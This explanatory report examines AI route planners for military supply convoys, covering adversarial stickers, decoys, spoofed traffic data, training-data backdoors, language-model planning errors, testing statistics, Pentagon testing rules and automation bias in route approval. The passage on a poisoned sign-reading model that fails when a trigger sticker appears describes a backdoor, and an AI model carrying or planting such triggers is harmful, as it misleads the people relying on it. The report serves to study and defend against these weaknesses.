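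The best-known experiments concern road signs. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the target model misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. People would have taken the stickers for graffiti. A model that classifies ground from aerial images could have a similar weakness, and if it labelled marsh as firm ground, it would put a false edge in the route graph. But the 84.8% figure can't be assumed to hold for terrain, because a sign fills much of the frame at close range, while a drone sees a field from many heights and angles and in changing light.

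One defence is to include manipulated images in training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues did this in 2017 with small photographs of animals and vehicles. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, while accuracy on untouched photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Later methods have done better. For ground vehicles, adding a second kind of sensor may help more, since a pattern that fools a camera doesn't change a laser scan or a reading from a cone penetrometer.

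Decoys can mislead a planner even when its model has no flaw. In Kosovo in 1999, according to a *Newsweek* investigation the following year, Serbian forces protected a bridge by stretching plastic sheeting across the river nearby, and NATO aircraft repeatedly bombed the imitation. A route planner fooled by a false bridge could send vehicles to a crossing that doesn't exist. A dummy gun may be more useful to an enemy, because it can divert a convoy onto a route the enemy prefers. If the staff treat each percentage point of risk as equal to 10 minutes of travel, a dummy that adds two points to the 60-minute bridge route raises its total to 80. The planner then sends the truck by the 75-minute route through the village, where the enemy can set the real ambush.

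False map data can also mislead a route planner. In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert slowly pulled a handcart holding 99 phones along nearly empty streets, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. An enemy could similarly corrupt a military map that updates from vehicles' reported speeds by capturing or imitating the reporting devices. Staff can require two independent kinds of evidence, such as a vehicle track and a drone image, before marking a road open or closed. This delays genuine warnings, so it makes sense to require more evidence for marking a road open than for marking it closed.

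By poisoning training data, an attacker can plant a hidden fault in a model before it is fielded. Tianyu Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a sign-reading model could perform normally on ordinary tests but fail when a particular sticker was present. When they retrained the model for a different country's signs, the fault survived and cut accuracy by 25% on average whenever the sticker appeared. Ordinary test images don't contain the sticker, so a good test score doesn't rule out such a fault. Buyers have to control where the data comes from and who can change it. They can also compare the model's output with a simple physical formula and examine where the two disagree.

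Satellite spoofing is another such attack, since it corrupts the planner's starting point. Only the attacks using stickers and poisoned data depend on machine learning. Dijkstra's algorithm, which involves no learning, would also plan a route over the false bridge.

### Language models as movement planners

General-purpose language models are the newest candidates for planning work. They are trained mostly on text, so they can produce a convincing march order without having a road network to search. In *CartoMapQA* (2025), which tests models on reading maps, the most common fault in one model's failed routes was moving between roads that do not connect (26%). Other faults included misread or invented road names (17%) and driving the wrong way down a one-way street (2%). The model did much worse on long routes than on those with one or two turns.

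Current planning software still sometimes invents places. *CRAFT* (Elmahallawy and Eldawy, 2026) tested models on requests for California road trips with several stops and constraints. Models planning alone answered between 20% and 27% of the requests correctly, and for two of them only 52% and 60% of the proposed stops matched real places. A convoy commander would soon notice that a fuel point is missing from the map, but might not notice that a real one is too far away to reach with the fuel available.

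Most military tests cover the planning around a movement. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models packets of ten to twelve staff documents and asked for a mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before proposing a plan. The best model got 62% of the experts' checklist right. Models met 58% of requirements when one document stated the answer, and 33% when they had to infer it. About 60% of the failures were omissions.

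An omission is hard for a reviewing officer to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. In a movement brief, the omission could be a decision point, such as the last junction where the convoy can still turn back. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have human staffs write briefs for comparison, so 62% might be better or worse than a tired staff would manage.

In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.94 in open terrain to 0.80 in cities, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.85 to 0.64. All nine models did best on conventional wars between states, which the researchers attribute to the amount written about such wars. If they are right, the lower scores in other settings reflect distribution shift. But cities are also harder for human planners, and it isn't clear from the scores whether the drop there comes from unfamiliarity or difficulty.

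Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) describes a 101st Airborne brigade that used language models in a large exercise in April. The models helped it issue a warning order in under half an hour, and its battalions finished their own orders 72 hours ahead of time. But the brigade did not use them to develop courses of action because, according to its commander, Col. Ryan Bell, they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". This is one commander's judgement about one set of tools, and it is in some tension with the Army's own work on COA-GPT.

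This is consistent with an attempt to automate the same step for battalions. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a commercial Palantir platform and tested it on scenarios created by senior military professionals. The platform produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and lacked good map graphics.

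### Letting a solver find the route

Ordinary software can easily catch most of these routing errors. A program can check whether two roads meet, add up the fuel, and compare the arrival time with the deadline. In *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, Shim and Wei (2026) had a language model write a route, checked it against the rules, and sent invalid routes back with the broken rule named. The share of valid routes rose from about 86% to 95%, with models that are now old.

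Only problem types already in their library got an external check. For a new type, the model had to check its own answer and could repeat the misinterpretation that caused the error. *MMP-A** (2026) checks earlier, before the path search. A model suggests waypoints across a map, the software discards any inside obstacles, and an A* search finds the path between the rest.

In CRAFT, the model turns the request into four short pieces of code instead of writing the route itself. The code sets up the starting conditions, updates them along each road, compares two partial routes and recognises a finished one. A search based on Dijkstra's algorithm then uses this code to find a route on the real road network. If a truck must refuel on the way, the search treats reaching a crossroads with 5 litres of fuel and reaching it with 50 as different situations, and resets the fuel level at a fuel point.

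With this division of labour, up to 93% of answers on the main set of tests were correct, against at most 42% for the best competing method. The route was optimal in up to 88% of cases. This is strong evidence for using a solver, at least when maps are accurate and the traffic is not under fire.

A solver can still produce a useless route that satisfies the rules. In the tests for *LLMAP* (2025), one solver tended to go straight from start to finish and skip the stops, since a route without stops breaks no time limits. A supply truck that never collected its shells would pass such a test. When the researchers required the solver to complete the stops, it broke the rules that linked one stop to another.

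The model can also give the solver the wrong problem. Suppose an officer types "avoid the bridge after dark" and the model leaves out "after dark". Even if the solver works correctly, it will send a truck through the village at noon, which takes 15 minutes longer than necessary. If the model drops the whole instruction, the truck may be on the bridge at midnight. Elmahallawy and Eldawy's system first converts the request into a table of destinations, limits and required stops. A military version should show the officer that table before the search begins, because a missing instruction is easier to spot there than on a finished route.

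### Bad inputs and unexplained changes

Using a fixed algorithm does not prevent a planner from being misled by a false bridge, a dummy gun or outdated drone ranges. Because the algorithm searches for the lowest total cost, the route it chooses is more likely than most of the thousands of alternatives to include a stretch whose cost is too low by mistake.

An analyst can work out how a fixed planner will respond to a change. The bridge route's 15-minute margin over the village route, for instance, is the difference between their totals. A learned planner might change its route after a two-minute delay, or after a seasonal change in colours that has nothing to do with travel time. Testers can look for such route changes by varying the inputs, but they cannot get the margin directly from the model and may miss the combination of inputs that triggers a change.

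Language models can also fail because a supplier's safeguards stop an answer. In the MA-Bench tests, a content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one of the ten scenarios and four out of five for another. The text ended mid-sentence with no refusal message. A staff relying on such a model for movement orders would need a second way to produce them, and should practise it in advance.

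## Testing a route planner before relying on it

Looking at a few of its routes is a poor way to judge a route planner, because a route chosen for a bad reason may look as sensible as any other. Testers have to let it plan many movements, under conditions they wrote down beforehand, and count what happens. The work has six steps, ordered so that most bad planners fail before anybody drives:

1. Define the conditions in which units will use the planner.
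2. Choose what to compare it with.
3. Test it in simulation.
4. Remove or corrupt its inputs one at a time.
5. Run field trials with real vehicles and real staff.
6. Monitor it in service, and repeat earlier steps when the software or the war changes.

### Conditions, comparisons and broken inputs

A useful definition of the test conditions is narrow. It might cover loaded trucks on roads and tracks, outside the spring thaw, facing drones with a range of up to 30 kilometres, with threat reports no more than 12 hours old. If the enemy then fields a drone that reaches 50 kilometres, the staff know that the test results no longer apply. Testers should also set the pass mark at this stage, because it is tempting to change it once the results are in.

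The fastest route is the easiest baseline to beat. Černý and colleagues' 22-fold improvement, for instance, was over a fixed route that the enemy already knew. Experienced staff are a fairer comparison, as long as they get the same reports as the software and only as much time as they would have on a normal night. Comparing the planner with a conventional solver shows whether its learned part contributes anything. Yücel's result of 30 flights out of 30 would have looked like strong evidence for machine learning if A* and Dijkstra's algorithm had not been tested too. The planner and everything it is compared with should plan the same movements, because otherwise one could come out ahead just by getting easier nights.

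Testers need a simulator that the developers did not use to train the planner. Otherwise, a planner that learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator, such as an enemy observer who looks only every ten seconds, will score highly for doing so. Somebody should also play the enemy, because a person trying to beat the planner will find weaknesses that randomly placed threats would not reveal.

Next, testers put errors into the planner's inputs. Good software should detect some of them. For those it cannot detect, testers measure how much harm they do.

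| Input | What testers do | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Shift it by 600 metres over ten minutes | A warning that it disagrees with the wheels |
| Threat reports | Stop them for 36 hours | Risk estimates that return to the average, and a visible age |
| Link to the server | Cut it halfway through a journey | A usable stored route and a clear notice |
| Bridge status | Mark a destroyed bridge as open | The extra delay, since the software cannot know |

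Suppose a planner has eight inputs, each of which can be correct, missing or wrong. Testing each fault on its own takes 16 tests, testing faults in every pair of inputs takes another 112, and testing every combination takes 6,561. Testing pairs is worthwhile because one jammer can remove both the satellite position and the threat reports. A simulator can run all 6,561 combinations, but a field trial can include only a handful, so testers should choose the ones that harmed the planner's routes most in simulation.

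### What to measure

The basic results are how many movements arrived, how many people and vehicles were lost, and how long the journeys took. Average travel time is the easiest to collect and the most misleading, because it can hide rare, serious delays. If a planner strands a convoy for five hours once in 1,000 movements, the average rises by only 18 seconds.

Losing trucks can even lower the average travel time. Suppose 90 out of 100 trips take 50 minutes each and ten difficult ones take 120, for an average of 57. If all ten trucks on the difficult trips are lost when using a new planner, those trips have no arrival time, so the average covers only the other 90 and falls to 50 minutes. A report that listed only travel times would show a seven-minute improvement. Testers should report losses alongside the average, as well as the slowest few journeys.

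Calibration means that the stated risks match what happens. If the planner gives each of 200 movements a 2% risk of loss, about four should end in a loss. One loss or eight could easily be luck, but twelve would mean the planner is badly underestimating the danger. Comparing routes with one another would not reveal this error or ARGUS's unexplained division by 20.

Testers have to check calibration on the routes the planner chose, because risk estimates can be accurate on average and still be too low for those routes. Suppose ten routes each have a true risk of 5%, and the estimates are typically off by two percentage points, as often too high as too low. The ten estimates will average about 5%, but the planner picks the route with the lowest one. If the errors are independent, that lowest estimate will average about 1.9%, so the commander will typically see less than half the true risk.

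Two further measures, the rate of impossible routes and recovery time, cover faults that staff would notice quickly. The first is the share of routes that use roads that don't meet or bridges too weak for the vehicle. A simple program can catch these routes, but testers should also record the rate before that check, since a planner that often invents roads probably makes other mistakes that the check misses. Recovery time includes both how long the planner takes to warn that an input has failed and how long it takes to use the input again once it is back. Navigation software that keeps rejecting genuine satellite fixes would do badly on the second of these.

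The accuracy of a component can't replace measures of operational performance. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned in a report on testing military AI that technical measures may not track operational performance. For instance, a more accurate terrain classifier may not help trucks deliver more shells if the trucks were already avoiding the ground that the old one misclassified.

### The NATO demonstration in Michigan

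The best-documented field trial of the terrain part of route planning took place in September 2018 at Michigan Technological University's Keweenaw Research Center. NATO sponsored the trial and the US Army's vehicle research centre ran it, to compare predictions from the old NATO Reference Mobility Model and its successors with a real vehicle's performance. Aliotta (2018) explained in *TARDEC hosts NATO-sponsored demo of Mobility Prediction Software* that such testing matters because wrong predictions leave vehicles immobilised.

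The vehicle was the Fuel Efficiency Demonstrator Alpha. *The Data Used in the Next Generation NATO Reference Mobility Model* (Gerth, Bradley and colleagues, 2019) gives its weight as 12 tons. That looks like a mistake, because Balling, Rydahl-Haastrup and colleagues (2019), who took part in the comparison, call it a light tactical vehicle. The weight matters to anyone reusing the results because it is a main input to every soft-soil formula.

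Mobility Engineering Technology's *Predicting Mobility in Military Operational Scenarios*, by engineers who worked on the programme, describes the design. The organisers drove the vehicle to collect calibration data for the computer models. Software companies and other developers then simulated it on paved surfaces and soft soil, using both the simple and the complex soil methods, and compared their predictions with live runs. Balling and colleagues entered software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The organisers concentrated on soft and marginal ground because it is typical of land combat.

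The engineers' account gives no error figures for any surface. It says modern methods "hold the promise" of cutting prediction errors tenfold, but this is a hope expressed by the people who built them. A convoy planner would need separate error figures for soft soil and for pavement, where the vehicle's ability to drive was never in doubt. An overall accuracy score would not be enough either. If 90 out of 100 fields are passable, a map that marks all 100 "go" is 90% accurate but identifies none of the ten where trucks would get stuck.

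According to *A Limited NRMM Validation Study for ISTVS*, the old model's main output is a vehicle's top speed on a patch of uniform ground, treated as infinitely long. This leaves out the time the vehicle spends accelerating. Suppose a vehicle leaves mud at 10 kilometres an hour and reaches 100 metres of firm ground, where the model gives a top speed of 50. If it accelerates at half a metre per second squared, it reaches only 37 by the far side and takes 15 seconds to cross, instead of the 7 implied by the top speed. The error always overstates the vehicle's speed, and it is largest where the ground changes every hundred metres or so. Drawing random soil values, as a stochastic map does, would not remove it.

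Errors in an operation are probably larger than those in the Michigan trial. The developers had measurements of the vehicle and the soil, while a staff planning a move across enemy-held ground may have only an old soil map and yesterday's weather. The trial also covered only one vehicle at one site.

Gerth and colleagues made all the data available to other researchers, who can now test new models against the same runs. But developers can also tune their software to those runs, so a good score on the Michigan data gradually becomes weaker evidence. NATO scheduled a second demonstration for May 2022 in Trier, Germany, this time with military planners among the intended audience.

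### How many clean movements are enough?

Suppose a planner completes 300 comparable movements without a loss. Its true loss rate could still be above zero, because a planner can be lucky. If each movement has a chance *p* of a loss, and the movements are independent, the chance of *n* clean movements in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the loss rate is 1%, the chance of completing 300 movements without a loss is about 5%. Testers usually rule out any loss rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so 300 movements without a loss show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. For n movements without a loss, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such movements.

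A loss along the way raises the number:

| Losses during the test | Movements needed to show a rate below 1% | Movements needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A brigade that sends out two convoys a night would need five months to complete 300 movements and more than four years to complete 3,000. The developers would have retrained the planner many times by then, and strictly speaking, the count of movements restarts with each new version.

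Vehicles that travel together do not count separately. If 300 trucks moved in 30 convoys of ten, and whatever threatened one truck threatened the whole convoy, the test amounts to 30 movements and the limit is about 10%.

Showing that one planner is safer than another takes even more movements. If 2% of movements are lost on the staff's routes and 1% on the planner's, a test needs about 2,300 movements with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ukraine's ground robots make that many trips in a few days, but a test would also have to count failed trips.

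### Adapting enemies and unchosen routes

This arithmetic holds only if later movements are comparable to the tested ones, and enemy drone crews, unlike bridges and bogs, can adapt to the planner's routes. Suppose a new planner's routes lose only 0.2% of movements while the enemy is still watching the old roads, but 5% once the enemy has found the new ones. There is a 55% chance that the first 300 movements will all be completed without a loss if the enemy hasn't found the new routes by then. The staff would then conclude that the loss rate is below 1%, but if the enemy found the routes at that point, they would lose about five of the next 100 movements.

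Three thousand movements would not solve the problem, because most would date from before the enemy changed methods. More recent movements are better evidence, but there are fewer of them. Testers can get some warning by having an opposing force watch the planner's routes for several weeks of an exercise and then try to ambush the next movement. Monitoring in service should also look for losses that cluster in time, which a yearly average would hide.

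Records of past movements also don't show what would have happened on the routes not taken. If a truck takes a village road instead of a bridge and arrives, nobody learns whether it would have made it across the bridge. An ambush drone may have waited there all day and left no trace. A planner's record can therefore show whether its choice turned out well or badly, but not whether it was better than the staff's.

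Staff can learn more from a test by recording which route they would have chosen themselves. Only the movements on which they and the planner disagree help show which is better. If they agree four times out of five, the test needs five times as many movements as it would if they always disagreed.

Planners that choose routes at random also make it possible to compare the safety of different roads. If officers chose the routes, they might use the village road mainly on dangerous days, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Even with random choice, the comparison needs enough trips. Suppose the planner sends 80 trips over the bridge and loses four, and sends 20 through the village and loses none. Twenty trips without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to 14%, so these results don't establish that the village road is safer than the bridge, where 5% of trips were lost.

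Simulation can fill in the missing outcomes, but the results depend on its designers' beliefs about the enemy. If the planner's risk estimates rest on the same beliefs, the simulated results will match those estimates even if the beliefs are wrong.

### Testing rules in late 2026

Under American rules, route software can count as AI even if an officer approves every route. The most detailed of these rules, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* on operational testing, took effect in December 2024. Its definition of AI includes systems that make recommendations, so it covers decision support as well as robots.

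The manual requires much of the test programme set out above. Testers must hold back a dataset that the developers never see and that includes conditions unlike those in training. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and try attacks such as poisoned data. After fielding, the programme must monitor the data for drift and have criteria for when to test again. The manual also warns that the same training inputs can produce different models, which is a good reason to test each retrained version.

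However, it does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It covers a planner that uses a conventional search and a terrain model trained on labelled images, but not planners trained by trial and error or language models that draft movement plans. The general rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) still apply to systems the department acquires, but the excluded software, which most needs special test procedures, will have none at least until the department writes the promised update.

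The changes in 2025 were mostly guidance. In February, the department published the *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which helps government teams plan tests during development. In September, it published a second guidebook, on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025), which is more relevant to a robot that drives itself than to a program that suggests a route to a dispatcher. The second guidebook lists Directive 3000.09 among its policies, but that directive governs autonomy in weapons, so it would not normally apply to a planner for supply trucks. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave the office responsible for the December 2024 manual with 46 people, about half its previous staff.

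In 2026 the emphasis moved to speed. In January the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that includes a project on AI agents for battle management and decision support and another on faster simulation (Department of War, 2026). Each project has one accountable leader, an aggressive timetable and monthly reports to senior officials, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In February the department's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) added procedures for cyber testing during development, which are relevant to any planner that takes in data over a network. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, also lists a new process for setting requirements in January and a revised acquisition instruction in April.

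GAO, Congress's auditor, made 13 recommendations on weapon testing, including involving testers earlier and getting continuing input from users. The department fully agreed with seven. As of March 2026, according to GAO, it planned to revise its testing policies by the end of the year. It was also seeking software that would test and monitor AI models continuously, including under attack and with people in the loop, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*.

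Allied rules are looser or more general. The NATO standard for mobility models, issued in July 2021, includes benchmarks for checking the software, but it is a recommendation. It also covers only terrain, so a planner with a useless threat map could still meet it. Britain's JSP 936, a defence ministry directive from November 2024, applies to military AI throughout its life, including testing. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

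### Field it now or wait?

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the two CSET researchers who studied ammunition resupply, want the Pentagon to put decision-support tools into command centres during real operations. They argue this would build a community of experienced users and give software engineers feedback they can't get elsewhere. Transcom's experience in the Iran war supports their argument, since some of the tools that engineers built on its operations floor were still in use months later.

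Slow planning also does harm, though no test report records it. The American military still plans its daily air sorties on a decades-old 72-hour cycle. Suppose a brigade makes 60 movements a month and loses 3% of them with its existing way of planning, but would lose 2% with new software. Every five months of delay in adopting the software would then mean three more lost movements.

Nobody knows in advance that the rate will be 2%. If it is 4%, every five months of early use loses three movements instead of saving three. Even if the staff knew the old rate exactly, they would need feedback from about 2,500 movements to have a good chance of noticing a rise from 3% to 4%, which would take more than three years at 60 movements a month. Early fielding is a poor way to find rare faults that kill people, though it is a good way to find faults that occur every day, such as a confusing display,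 a missing fuel point or a route over a road that doesn't exist.

Advocates of delay can also argue that the software will keep changing while evidence accumulates. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Pentagon's buying process can keep pace with systems that depend on changing data and models. The Pentagon's research office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. Monthly progress reports make this worse, because a month is long enough to show a new feature but usually too short to reveal a 1% loss rate.

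An army that waited for proof of a 0.1% loss rate would never field the software, and existing methods never had to meet that standard. It is better to field the software early and give its routes little weight at first. In a command centre, it can plan every movement alongside the staff, who follow their own routes and record where the two differ. This exposes missing data, impossible routes and slow recovery without putting a driver on a road the software chose. It reveals almost nothing about how the enemy would respond to the software's routes, because no convoy follows them.

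Cargo robots can supply some of that evidence. CNAS argues that safety rules for tests should reflect the different risk to human lives when a system is uncrewed, and a unit can accept losing a robot to learn about a route when it could not accept losing a crew. Robots are slower and smaller than trucks, and the enemy may treat them differently, so their losses don't directly predict how trucks would fare. If the robots' losses are no worse on the planner's routes than on the staff's, the unit has some reason to try the planner's routes with crewed trucks, starting with movements where the planner and the staff agree.

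## Approving a route: what human oversight can and cannot catch

Even a planner that passes its tests will sometimes propose a bad route, and armed forces usually rely on an officer to reject it. Suppose that at two in the morning the software proposes sending a truck carrying shells across a bridge. The screen shows a line on a map, a journey time of 60 minutes, a 2% risk of loss and a button marked "approve". The officer has never seen the bridge, did not collect the threat reports, and has only a few minutes before the next route appears.

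The person approving a route will easily catch a mistake that contradicts something she already knows. If a driver told her an hour ago that a bridge on the route was closed, she will reject the route at once. To catch other mistakes, she has to know where to look.

### Five things to check

| Check | In the shell delivery | Reason to send the route back |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | The last report on the bridge is eight hours old | Someone could get a newer report before the truck leaves |
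| Risk weight | One percentage point of risk counts as 10 minutes | Nobody chose that figure for this cargo and crew |
| Rejected alternatives | The village route takes 75 minutes and has a 1% risk | The software offers no route over different ground |
| Conditions for turning back | The driver calls from the crossroads before going on to the bridge | The driver would learn of trouble only after the last good place to turn |
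| Authority to reroute | The driver may switch to the village road | The only person who can decide may be out of radio contact |

The first three checks work best together. With these figures the bridge route scores 80 and the village route 85, so the village route becomes the better choice if the risk on the bridge route is more than half a percentage point higher than stated. That risk estimate depends on an eight-hour-old report, so the officer should spend her few minutes getting a new one. The software could help by showing the smallest change in each input that would reverse its recommendation.

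If the software draws its routes at random, the officer should check the odds before the draw instead of judging the road it picks.

### What the screen cannot show

The checklist won't reveal a drone crew that arrived after the last report, or a collapsed culvert that nobody has found. It also catches few errors in the map. An officer who compares the route with her digital map may feel she has verified it, but if the planner used the same map, a destroyed bridge will look intact in both. She needs a separate source, such as a call to the engineers, a drone flight, or a driver who came back that way that evening.

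A finished route also gives little sign that a language model dropped part of her request before the search began.

She also cannot tell whether 2% is the right figure. If the true risk is 6%, the truck will still arrive 94 times out of 100, so she could approve such routes for weeks without noticing the error. Only calibration tests over many movements can find it.

### How people come to accept bad routes

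Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other available evidence should have led the person to reject it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, looked for it in 30 airline pilots who had to reroute flights around storms. Ten pilots drew their own routes, and the computer calculated the time and fuel. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

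On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed a poor route between two severe thunderstorms that might have grown together. Of the ten pilots who automatically received the proposal, four chose that route. Three of those who could ask for routes and one of those who drew their own also chose it. With groups this small, the gap between four and one could easily be luck, since a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time even if the proposal had no influence.

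An earlier flight gives stronger evidence that the computer influenced pilots, although the route it suggested there was reasonable. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 18 took its suggestion. Of the ten who drew their own, two chose the same route and six stayed farther from the storm. Drawing the route one leg at a time had made them look closely at where it passed the storm and ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

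Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out detailed plans of more than one kind, so those who accepted the bad Texas route had done more than press a button. Several ruled out the better western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, then took the computer's eastern route by default, without asking what was wrong with it. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. An approving officer could make the same mistake by rejecting the village road because of a report of mud, then accepting the bridge because it is the only route left.

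The US Army Research Laboratory has run similar experiments on convoys. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments with 120 people recruited through a university. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages. Software called RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Messages from a commander contained the information needed to spot the wrong ones, such as a report that a danger had passed.

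In the first experiment, participants who got no reasons for the proposals accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones. Six of those 20 people accepted all six. The simulation paused until participants chose, but this group took only about eight seconds on average. The low stakes may have encouraged them to accept. Wright and colleagues had told participants that the proposed road was at least as safe as the original, so accepting a wrong proposal meant only a needless detour.

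People who distrust route-planning software may still fail to correct all its mistakes. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) asked 247 people recruited online to correct plans for sending trucks to delivery regions. The plans came from four simulated advisers that were between 40% and 100% accurate. Participants trusted the less accurate advisers less, but their corrected plans were still significantly worse than those they made with the perfect adviser.

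Frame and colleagues suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Participants with the perfect adviser could get a perfect score by changing nothing, and no group planned without advice, so the results don't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

### Rejecting good advice

An officer who rejects every route the software proposes avoids automation bias but loses the good routes too. Rejecting correct output can also kill people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

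Kahn and colleagues measured both kinds of error in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had ten seconds or less to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022.

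The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both percentages are low partly because they are out of all trials, including those where the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8% for a cadet and 18% for a member of the public, as estimated with a statistical model.

The reported rates at which cadets rejected correct advice, 44.4% and 45.1%, may be less alarming than they look, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the number of trials doesn't fit that description. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes roughly 524 trials in all. The published count is 516, nearly all of them.

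They also define following advice as changing one's answer, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Much of the 44% may therefore be agreement with the advice, which makes it an unreliable estimate of how often officers would refuse a good route.

The RoboLeader results are easier to interpret. In the first experiment, participants rejected 6% to 9% of the good proposals, depending on what the software displayed. Accepting bad advice was the bigger problem, at least in that experiment.

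### Explanations and data ages

Wright and colleagues varied two things that a designer could change in a real planner. Some participants saw no reason for each proposal, some saw a short reason, and some saw the reason with the age of the report behind it. In the first experiment, the map showed possible dangers only on the current route. In the second, with different participants, it showed them on both routes. The table gives the average number of wrong proposals accepted, out of six:

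| Display | Dangers shown on current route only | Dangers shown on both routes |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 3.25 | 0.98 |
| Reason | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Reason and age of report | 2.65 | 1.50 |

A short explanation cut the errors by about two thirds when participants knew nothing about the alternative route, but made almost no difference when the map showed both routes. Showing the dangers on both routes had the largest effect, because it helped even participants who got no explanation. An army with money for only one improvement should therefore make its maps show the dangers on both routes.

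In the first experiment, adding the age of each report made matters worse, probably because nobody had told participants how to use that information. This is a problem for a checklist that begins with the age of the data. A label of "4 hours" means little by itself, because a report on a bridge's strength may stay accurate for a month and a report on a drone crew for only an hour. The display should show whether the report is too old for its subject and what the officer can do about it.

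Explanations also fail when they repeat what people can already see. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a study of automated help in spotting hostile ships, explanations did not make participants more accurate. Once people had picked the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, which left little for an explanation to add. Similarly, an officer looking at the map can already see that the bridge route is shorter, so she would learn more from a note that the software has assumed the bridge is open.

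Asking users which display they trust is a poor way to choose one. In the first RoboLeader experiment, participants who saw only the reason for each proposal trusted the software least but accepted the fewest wrong proposals. Those who also saw the report's age trusted the software more and accepted over twice as many wrong proposals.

### Confidence figures

The cadet experiment used a simple confidence label that described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the first label and 4.6% with the second, while the public hardly distinguished between the two labels.

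Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets respond sensibly to evidence of testing. That is a reasonable habit, but the experiment varied the label and the correctness of the advice separately, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. A convincing label will therefore sway officers whether or not it is accurate.

A figure such as "92% confident" is also ambiguous, because it could be the chance that the truck arrives, that the soil is clay, or that no better route exists. A range for the risk is more useful to the officer approving the route. If the risk on the bridge route could be from 1% to 4%, its score runs from 70 to 100, while the village route scores 85. The officer can then see that the data do not show which route is better. The range also needs calibration testing, because the software's estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong.

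### Planning first and comparing routes

Asking the officer to plan before she sees the software's route may help, since the pilots in Layton and colleagues' experiment who drew their own routes thought harder about the weather. But those pilots never saw an automatic proposal, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have resisted a bad one. The cadets answered before receiving advice, but so did everyone they were compared with, so neither experiment isolates the effect of committing to an answer first.

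Planning every route twice would also use up most of the time the software saves. A quicker option is for the officer to note "bridge" or "village" and one reason before seeing the software's proposal, which takes perhaps half a minute. If the proposal differs from her choice, she has a specific question to settle.

Showing several routes is the best-supported remedy, provided that the routes differ substantially. Layton and colleagues recommend displaying the best route of each kind, such as one on each side of a storm. For the truck, that means showing a bridge route and a village route, rather than three bridge routes that differ by one side street. Layton and colleagues also warn that people may fixate on the routes they are shown and miss a better one, so the officer should still be able to draw her own.

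She also needs that freedom because people reasonably disagree about risk. On one of the test flights, a third of the pilots chose a route that used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer because it kept them farther from the storm, and the software could not have shown that this choice was wrong.

### Training on planted errors

The cadets' better results are encouraging for training but do not prove that it works. The cadets were also better at the task itself. They got 77% of the practice identifications right, while the public got 52%, which is about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to follow advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and general knowledge of AI, but people were not assigned to West Point at random, so other differences between the groups could still explain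 it.

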